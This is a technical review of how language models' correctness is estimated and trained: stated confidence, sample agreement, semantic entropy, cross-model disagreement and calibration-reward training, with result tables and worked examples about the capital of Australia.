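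Rewarding agreement can also produce a useless model, such as one that gives the same wrong answer every time and reports a 100% frequency for it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the general risk and recommend combining consistency with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers. That may not be enough to preserve the spread of answers, because ordinary post-training itself contributes to mode collapse.

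## Stated confidence and agreement across samples as signs of correctness

People who ask how confident a model is usually want to know whether its answer is right. The common scores for estimating this use the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its independently sampled answers, or both.

### One question, several scores

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" in five separate runs and states a confidence each time. It writes "Canberra" (90%), "It's Canberra" (80%), "Sydney" (80%), "Canberra" (100%) and "Sydney" (70%).

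| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, first run only | | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over runs with the most common answer | (0.9 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.90 |
| Agreement rate | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| Hybrid: average of stated confidence and agreement | (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid: Canberra's share of all stated confidence | 2.7 / 4.2 | 0.64 |

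Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of the answers rather than their wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it in three steps. The software samples several answers, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and takes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Without grouping, the five answers above would count as three different texts and have an entropy of 1.52 bits. A small model trained to recognise implication groups the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of trivia answers and 96% of answers in a conversational dataset.

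The group probabilities can come from the share of samples in each group, as in the table, or from token probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues use token probabilities, but the estimator printed in their paper averages −log p over the distinct groups, counting each group once. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, while the true entropy is 0.33 nats. Giving equal weight to every item in a list of distinct answers is the same mistake.

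Unlike the agreement rate, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If six of ten runs give Canberra, the agreement rate is 0.6 whether the other four all give Sydney or each give a different city. The entropy is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.77 in the second.

### Asking for several guesses

Early tests found that models put too much confidence in their answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the agreement rate over ten samples with prompts that requested one, two or four guesses and the probability that each was correct. They used the probability of the guess the model rated highest. The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error on trivia, science exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. (Their definition of the measure mentions squared gaps, so the figures may not be comparable with those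 from other papers.)

| Method | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Two guesses | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Four guesses gave much better calibration than one on the two harder sets, but they did not improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.843 with one guess and 0.815 with four on science, and 0.622 and 0.619 on misconceptions, on a measure of accuracy when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. Tian and colleagues also rescaled all the confidences by a single factor fitted on questions with known answers. This left a calibration error on science of 0.084 with one guess and 0.059 with four, so a simple correction would have provided most of the benefit of the extra guesses.

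Tian and colleagues compare the effect to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. A simpler cause may also be that a model that writes 30% next to Sydney has to write 70% or less next to Canberra for the probabilities to be consistent. This works with any plausible alternatives, even ones the model would never give in a separate run, so the list doesn't have to be a sample. Listing alternatives would also lower confidence on questions the model usually answers correctly, which may be why GPT-4's error on trivia rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

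Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidences mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC of the five models they tested, but it was only 0.63. With GPT-3.5, they compared a single list of guesses with five independent samples. The list had an average calibration error of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.187 and 0.730 for agreement among the samples. Nearly all of the samples' advantage in AUROC came from school arithmetic, where they scored 0.927 and the list scored 0.585. Across the other four datasets, the advantage averaged about 0.01. Only the samples included written reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of listing.

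One of their hybrids uses only the order of the guesses. It collects several lists and assumes that the model drew each one without replacement from a distribution P, so that

P(Canberra comes before Sydney) = P(Canberra) / [P(Canberra) + P(Sydney)]

It then finds the P that best fits the observed orders. With GPT-4 on six datasets, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.120 for plain agreement to 0.069, while AUROC hardly changed (0.669 to 0.676). The assumption fails for a model that always lists its answers from most to least likely, because the best fit then gives the first answer a probability of 100%.

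### Rating the alternatives separately

When a model rates each possible answer in a separate context, its probabilities can total more than 100%, and a high total can be a sign that its main answer is wrong. Writing all the probabilities in one list can hide this sign, because the model can make them add up to 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with no information about when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. Asked in one context about 1980 and in another about 1990, it might give each a 60% chance, because including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, an effect they call suggestibility. On 1,000 trivia questions, the ratings of a model's possible answers tended to have a higher total when its main answer was wrong.

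Their method has the model produce rival answers, rate each one in its own context, and divide the rating of the main answer by the total:

c(a) = r(a) / max(1, Σ r(b))

The sum includes the main answer's rating, and the maximum leaves that rating unchanged if the sum is below 1. Suppose the model rates Canberra at 0.9, Sydney at 0.6 and Melbourne at 0.3. The sum is 1.8, so Canberra's confidence falls to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. A small language model reduces the weight of other answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. The full method then averages the result with the agreement rate. If that rate is 0.6, the average is 0.55.

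The table compares the methods using Qwen3-8B on trivia and GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, trivia | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the main answer alone | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 |
| List of guesses with probabilities | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.338 / 0.632 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 |
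| Separate ratings, normalised | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 |
| Full method | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 |

The list did worse than the single rating with Qwen3-8B, so the early finding that several guesses help does not hold for every model. Increasing the samples from 10 to 100 barely improved the agreement rate, which remained worse than the full method with five samples and five rivals.

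These versions of the method need token probabilities, which many providers do not supply. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that uses only text. It takes the competing answers from the list of guesses but discards the probabilities written there and collects new ones in separate contexts. This is nearly a direct test of whether separate contexts help. For GPT-4.1, the calibration error fell from 0.338 to 0.213, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.632 to 0.607. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell from 0.535 to 0.208 and the AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.595. Rating the answers separately made the models less overconfident but hardly helped to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

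### More samples from reasoning models

Each sample from a model that reasons at length takes a lot of compute, so it matters how many samples a score needs. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. They scored answers by the agreement rate, by the stated confidence averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer, and by the average of the two. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance.

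| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

With two samples, combining stated confidence and agreement predicted correctness better than either score alone did with eight, in all three areas. Del and colleagues explain this by showing that the two scores are only weakly correlated when there are few samples, so each adds information.

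Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. With two samples, the agreement rate can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions get the same score. If the samples agree on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, the AUROC of the agreement rate is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.70, close to the measured figure for mathematics. Adding stated confidence ranks the questions within each of the two groups. Del and colleagues found that the weight of each score hardly mattered as long as both had some weight, as expected if each score mostly breaks the other's ties.

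The mathematics average should be read with some caution because one of its three tasks has only 60 competition problems, with a standard error of about 8 points at one sample. This task accounts for half of the rise in the score for stated confidence from 71.3 to 81.4. Without it, the rise would be from 73.7 to 81.2, and the combined score at two samples would be 81.6, still well ahead of stated confidence from one sample. Stated confidence was not always better than agreement. On law questions it reached only 59.4 with eight samples, compared with 66.8 for agreement.

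In a smaller study of newer models, stated confidence was also a better sign of correctness than agreement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further samples had 0.765 and 0.790. Averaging the two measures raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these changes are too uncertain to contradict the large gain that Del and colleagues found. For DeepSeek, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.09.

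Meyer and colleagues also had the models rate the same answers again under reworded prompts with the same meaning. The ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because they count right answers as wrong. When the researchers checked every apparent mistake by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%.

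### Confidence over many steps

When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by using tools, it is harder to tell what a stated confidence refers to. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model can be well calibrated on each step without being calibrated on the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps and correctly states a 90% chance of success for each. The chance that both succeed is 81% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. An agent's errors are unlikely to be independent because it reads its own earlier output at every step, as a model does when it writes a list.

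In tests on four models with tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did. Combining all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. For example, an agent that always states 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time in the first half of a task and 50% in the second looks perfectly calibrated overall. The good results on trivia therefore may not carry over to agents.

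### Errors that every sample repeats

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that a model makes every time. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature 0 and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 random samples. Semantic entropy computed from those samples is zero, so the error looks at least as certain as any right answer, and the AUROC for telling the two apart cannot exceed 0.5.

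*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) limits its claims to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model may sometimes give the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The paper explicitly excludes misconceptions that a model learned from its training data. On a benchmark built from such misconceptions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 in a test reported by *The Confidence Manifold* (2026).

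High agreement can be a poor sign of correctness, even on ordinary exam questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students collected from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%), although the two models had similar accuracy overall. Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. These models are now old and lack built-in reasoning.

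Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models, so that nothing else about them changed. The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If three of four wrong samples give Sydney and one gives Melbourne, C is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised C in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the averages with and without reasoning covered different questions. But C also rose in all nine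 comparisons limited to questions the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

This may help explain why Del and colleagues found agreement to be a much weaker sign of correctness when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. In Althoubi's tests, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on, so the weaker signal does not mean that reasoning makes answers less trustworthy overall. But agreement was less likely to reveal the errors that remained.

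### Comparing different models

Another model may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, measure how similar a model's answers are to one another and to answers from other models. If s is the similarity of two answers in meaning, from 0 to 1, their scores are

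A = 1 − average s between two answers from the same model

T = 1 − average s between one of its answers and one from another model

E = T − A

They treat A as aleatoric uncertainty, E as epistemic uncertainty and T as the total. Suppose a model always answers Sydney, while the other models answer Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 10%. If s is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise, A is 0, so sampling the first model repeatedly reveals no uncertainty, but E and T are both 0.9.

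The names are only loosely accurate. For the model in the first example, which answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, A is 0.48 and T is 0.42, so its epistemic uncertainty, T − A, would be −0.06. A cancels out when the two parts are added, so T is just the disagreement with other models.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, T predicted errors better than A on all ten main datasets. The gain in AUROC was 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents, 0.13 on translation, and smaller on arithmetic and common misconceptions. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest A, the wrong ones had clearly higher E than the right ones, so comparing models catches some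 of the errors that repeated sampling misses.

In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh told MIT News that using models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of choosing them. Like scores based on a single model, the method works less well on tasks with many valid answers, such as summarising an article.

Models from different companies also share some errors. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller sizes. If all the models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, they will agree, and T will be low even though the answer is wrong.

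## Training models to give several answers with calibrated confidences

Most of the models in these experiments learned to produce one good answer at a time, so the gap between a list and a distribution may come from training rather than from lists themselves. Training a model on whole sets of answers is one way to test this.

The standard training for reasoning models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt each question many times. An attempt gets one point if its answer matches an answer key and none otherwise, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose that, from all a model can work out, Canberra has a 60% chance of being correct, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. The model then scores highest on average by answering Canberra every time. *GFlowRL* (2026) instead trains models to give each response with a probability proportional to its reward.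 Other researchers keep the usual training but change what the model has to write.

### Adding a confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write one answer and a confidence q. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the reward:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the best answer is the one with the highest p. The expected reward is 0.36 for Canberra at 60% confidence, 0.20 for Canberra at 100%, and 0.09 for Sydney at 30%.

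Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules would encourage this even with the first term. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model would earn at most −0.19 on average for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

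Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining several paragraphs. Rewarding only correctness gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other benchmarks, RLCR helped less, reducing the error from 0.46 to 0.21. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the prompt. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without such an analysis.

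Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up these averages. With RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on the training task and often exceeded 1 on other tasks, though by less than with the ordinary reward. But RLCR does not restore variety, because the best strategy is still to give the same answer in every run.

### Rewarding a whole set

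Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend this to sets. The model thinks once and then writes K different answers, each with a confidence. If zᵢ is 1 when answer i is in the answer key and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ zᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)²

The first term counts the correct answers, and the second is the average Brier score. A simpler version uses only the first term. The model also earns a reward for following the required format. It loses all its rewards if it repeats an answer. If its confidences add up to more than 1 on a question with one correct answer, it loses only the format reward.

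To see why the best output is a calibrated set, let pᵢ be the probability that answer i is correct. The expected reward is

Σ pᵢ − (1/K) Σ [(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The confidences appear only in (qᵢ − pᵢ)², so the best choice is again qᵢ = pᵢ. Replacing an answer with a more probable one always increases the rest of the expression, so the best set consists of the K answers most likely to be correct. Suppose K = 2 and the probabilities of being correct are 60% for Canberra, 30% for Sydney and 10% for Melbourne. Answering Canberra with 60% confidence and Sydney with 30% earns 0.675 on average. Changing the confidences to 100% and 0% lowers the average to 0.55, and replacing Sydney with Melbourne at 10% lowers it to 0.535.

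When a question has several correct answers, the confidences can add up to more than 100%. For example, a calibrated model asked to name three US states would give each one 100% confidence.

### Sets against separate samples

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters on three tasks and compared three ways to get three answers. In the first, diagnosis, the model suggests illnesses from a patient's symptoms and history. In the second, it answers questions about a set of paragraphs, but the researchers often removed the relevant ones. In the third, it writes short Python programs. The table shows the results for models trained without the Brier term.

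| Task | Method | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Independent samples | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| | Same model, list prompt | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| | Model trained on sets | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Incomplete context | Independent samples | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| | Same model, list prompt | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| | Model trained on sets | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
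| Code | Independent samples | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | Same model, list prompt | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| | Model trained on sets | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

The fourth column gives the score for the first answer in a list or set, or for a random one of the independent samples. The third column's figures fit better as the number of different correct answers in a set than as the share of answers that are correct, which is what the formula printed by Puri and colleagues gives. If they were shares, a random sample on diagnosis would be correct 62% of the time, not the 50% in the fourth column.

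On diagnosis, the list prompt accounted for 0.05 of the gain over independent samples, and training on sets accounted for the other 0.12. On code, the list prompt did not help, so the whole gain came from training. On all three tasks, untrained models given the list prompt did worse than models trained on sets, so lists need not have poor coverage.

The diagnosis models' first answer in a list was worse than their answer in a separate run, and training did not fix this. One possible reason is that the reward without the Brier term is the same wherever the correct answer appears in the set, so it does not favor putting the best answer first. But with the Brier term added, the first answer in a set was still correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from an RLCR model. A doctor who reads only the first suggestion would be better off with the model trained to give one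 answer.

The baselines on the other two tasks are questionable. On questions with incomplete context, the reported rate at which three independent samples include the correct answer (0.17) is lower than the rate at which a random one of them is correct (0.19), when it should be at least as high. The models trained with confidences provide a safer comparison, with 0.27 for sets and 0.22 for independent samples. On code, the single-answer model's accuracy (0.29) is lower than that of an untrained model given the list prompt (0.34), so part of the improvement may be due to a weak baseline.

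Variety in code also means something different from variety in diagnoses. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In their example, the model writes three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, but one stores the text in variables first. A user who took such differences as a sign of uncertainty would be misled, because all three programs are correct.

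### Confidences that add up to one

With the Brier term, the calibration error of the first diagnosis was 0.01 in sets and 0.02 for single answers. On code, the error was lower for sets (0.37 against 0.53), but on the questions with incomplete context it was much higher (0.31 against 0.13).

Puri and colleagues attribute this failure to the models' strong tendency to write confidences that add up to 1. Fewer than 30% of the sets contained the correct answer, so a calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers outside the set. The reward allows totals below 1, but the models rarely learned to give them. Still, not every total can have been 1. The calibration error for whole sets was 0.44, but it would have been about 0.73 if every total had been 1 and 27% of sets contained the correct answer.

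Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, account for answers missing from the list by prompting a model for all plausible answers plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.10 with this method, 0.28 with a single stated confidence and 0.19 with two guesses and their probabilities. Qwen3-4B's errors were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.57 respectively, and removing "None of the above" raised its error from 0.33 to 0.50.

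They then trained models with RLCR. Qwen3-4B's error on open-ended questions fell to 0.09 with a full distribution, 0.15 with two guesses and 0.25 with a single confidence. The AUROC hardly differed (0.742 to 0.752), so the full distribution improved the confidence values more than their ranking. The reward scores only the answer with the highest probability and penalises probabilities that don't sum to 1, so it doesn't directly train the probabilities of the alternatives. Puri and colleagues, by contrast, score every answer.

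Asking for a distribution can also interfere with solving the problem. On olympiad mathematics, it lowered the untrained Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and raised its calibration error from 0.24 to 0.31. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a step-by-step derivation leads to one result and offers few natural alternatives. After training, accuracy rose to 74% and the error fell to 0.21.

### Stated confidences that training does not change

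The tendency to add up to 1 resembles a wider tendency of models to state high confidences even when they are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when three recent open models answered mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the sampled responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got high confidences too. RLCR improved the average calibration of Qwen3-8B, but the model still used only a few different confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

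The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If the model writes confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the training signal for cᵢ is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for writing cᵢ and J is the average reward over all the values the model writes. Suppose a model chooses between 95% and 50% on questions that it gets right half the time. The expected Brier penalty is 0.45 for writing 95% and 0.25 for writing 50%. If the model writes 50% in one attempt out of 100, the signal towards it is 0.002. If it writes 50% in half its attempts, the signal is about 25 times as strong.

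Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target across all 50 equals the success rate of 0.6. The training data include the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns confidences from both correct and wrong responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

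Starting from CalibSFT reduced RLCR's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. It raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. Both measures also improved, on average, for four other methods of training confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues did not test sets of answers, but fine-tuning a model on sets whose confidences total well below 1 might similarly help the method of Puri and colleagues.

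An earlier experiment on Gemma 3 4B failed because its training data lacked low confidences. The preregistered plan for *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* was to draw ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence from 5% to 95% according to how many were correct. The plan also called for keeping only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. After training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.509, down from 0.554, and its accuracy was 50%, down from 57%.

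Training on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan, produced the AUROC of 0.774 mentioned earlier. Training with the targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model trained on unshuffled targets had learned more than a format. But that model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for 992 of 1,000 test questions. Of the answers given 5% confidence, 22% were correct, and of those given 95%, 77% were correct. Accuracy again fell to 50%. A simple classifier using the original model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.837, so the model had usable information that its stated confidence did not convey.

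Although the title refers to self-consistency, the targets are based on how many answers are correct, not how many match. A model that wrongly answered Sydney ten times would get a target of 5%, even though its agreement rate is 100%. The near-perfect AUROC of the ten samples therefore depends on the answer key, and does not show that agreement alone predicts correctness that well.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks recent answers by confidence and finds the largest group of top-ranked answers whose error rate stays within a chosen limit. The training signal for an answer then depends on how its confidence compares with that of other answers, rather than on a fixed target.

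### Correct answers or the model's own answers

None of these rewards depends on how often the model would give each answer in separate runs. A model that always answers Canberra to the plain question may still earn the highest reward by giving Canberra 60% and Sydney 30%, which is calibrated but not faithful.

Puri and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that a model can learn to list the answers an answer key is likely to contain and, on some tasks, to state how likely each one is. This is narrower than their suggestion that the results point towards models that can explore their "full internal distribution". A doctor weighing several diagnoses needs such a list with probabilities, but someone who wants to know whether the model would give a different diagnosis if asked again still has to run it repeatedly or train it to predict the results of such runs.

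### Training the separate draws

Researchers can also train a model so that its separate answers follow a chosen distribution. Arabi and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which gives 64 separate answers to each prompt. Giving every answer the same score, based on the group's distance from the target, does not work because the training method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, leaving zero for every answer.

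They therefore score each answer by comparing its target probability with its frequency among the other 63 answers:

A = 2 × (target probability − share of the other answers that match)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model writes A 63 times and B once. Each A scores 2 × (0.7 − 62/63) = −0.57, and the B scores 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.60, so B becomes more likely. Arabi and colleagues prove that, apart from a small bias, training on these scores reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target on average. But if all 64 answers were A, their scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing. A model as collapsed as GPT-4o, which wrote A in all 200 calls, might therefore be hard to train this way, for the same reason that rare confidences are hard to reinforce.

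The table shows how far the model's answers were from the target, after subtracting the distance expected from a perfect sampler.

| Targets | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Same kinds of distribution, new parameters | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| New kinds of distribution | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The first two rows exclude one kind of distribution that has many rare outcomes. Fine-tuning directly on the target probabilities worked better on new parameters (0.09) but slightly worse on new kinds of distribution (0.41). It also lowered the model's general knowledge test score by 10 percentage points, while the reinforcement learning barely changed it.

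A second experiment trained the model to draw balls from an urn and answers from national opinion surveys. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on test prompts, and 61% to 72% on a new task about which books people prefer. When the prompts no longer stated the probabilities, and the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69%. This is the most encouraging result because the model could not have copied numbers from the prompt. However, counting balls is much easier than estimating opinions. The model's score on the knowledge test fell by 2 percentage points.

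The targets in *Sample What You Say* come from the prompts and the survey data, although the title may suggest that the model learns to match its own reports. Training a model's answers to match its own stated distribution would require using that distribution as the target, and if that distribution were wrong, the answers would become wrong too.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters to draw random numbers from named distributions. One method calculates the correct probability of each possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the possible outputs are 1, 2 and 12, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The first token should be 1 with probability 0.7, and the model should stop after that 1 with probability 0.5/0.7,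 or about 0.71. The other method trains the model on many random draws. Both methods typically reduced the error on new distributions by a factor of two to four.

This training on numbers also made some models' answers to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, more varied. Across 100 answers to each request, the first version raised the share of distinct answers from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B. The share fell for the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models. Many of the models also became worse at school arithmetic, possibly because the training examples were short answers without reasoning.

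The larger models could evidently still name a variety of cities, since none of the training examples named one. But there is no agreed target distribution for naming a random city, so the increase in variety does not show that the new proportions are right. Baldelli and colleagues found that the models predicted ordinary text about as well as before or better, which is evidence against the simple explanation that training flattened all their probabilities. A more direct test would be to ask the tuned models for the capital of Australia in many separate runs, because that question has one correct answer and extra variety would mean more mistakes.

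## Judging candidates and selecting the best of n

A list of three diagnoses that includes the right one helps a doctor only if someone can tell which one is right. Training on answer sets made a correct diagnosis more likely to appear somewhere in the set, but the first answer was not as reliable as an answer given alone. Developers often use the same model to generate the candidates and to judge them.

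### Is this answer true?

The simplest form of self-evaluation uses a new prompt that contains a question and one proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to (A). It comes directly from the token probabilities, unlike a stated confidence.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The judgements improved when the prompt also showed five answers the model had sampled separately at temperature 1. In one example, the model is asked for the third US president, and the five samples are Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then has to judge whether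 Monroe is right. The gain was large on every task with short answers, but smaller on programs and worked arithmetic solutions.

The extra samples could help by showing the judge the alternatives and, because independent samples can repeat, roughly how often the model produces each answer. A list of five different presidents would show only the alternatives.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge the alternatives without the counts. The method samples several answers, groups those with compatible meanings, and makes each group an option in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". The confidence in an answer is the probability of its option's letter. The table gives the AUROC for four of the seven models, first on trivia and then on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

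| Model | One answer, true or false | Every sample as an option | One option per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.832 / 0.729 | 0.903 / 0.778 | 0.927 / 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.890 / 0.785 | 0.874 / 0.741 | 0.940 / 0.850 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.886 / 0.799 | 0.901 / 0.742 | 0.935 / 0.853 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.737 / 0.609 | 0.914 / 0.787 | 0.930 / 0.843 |

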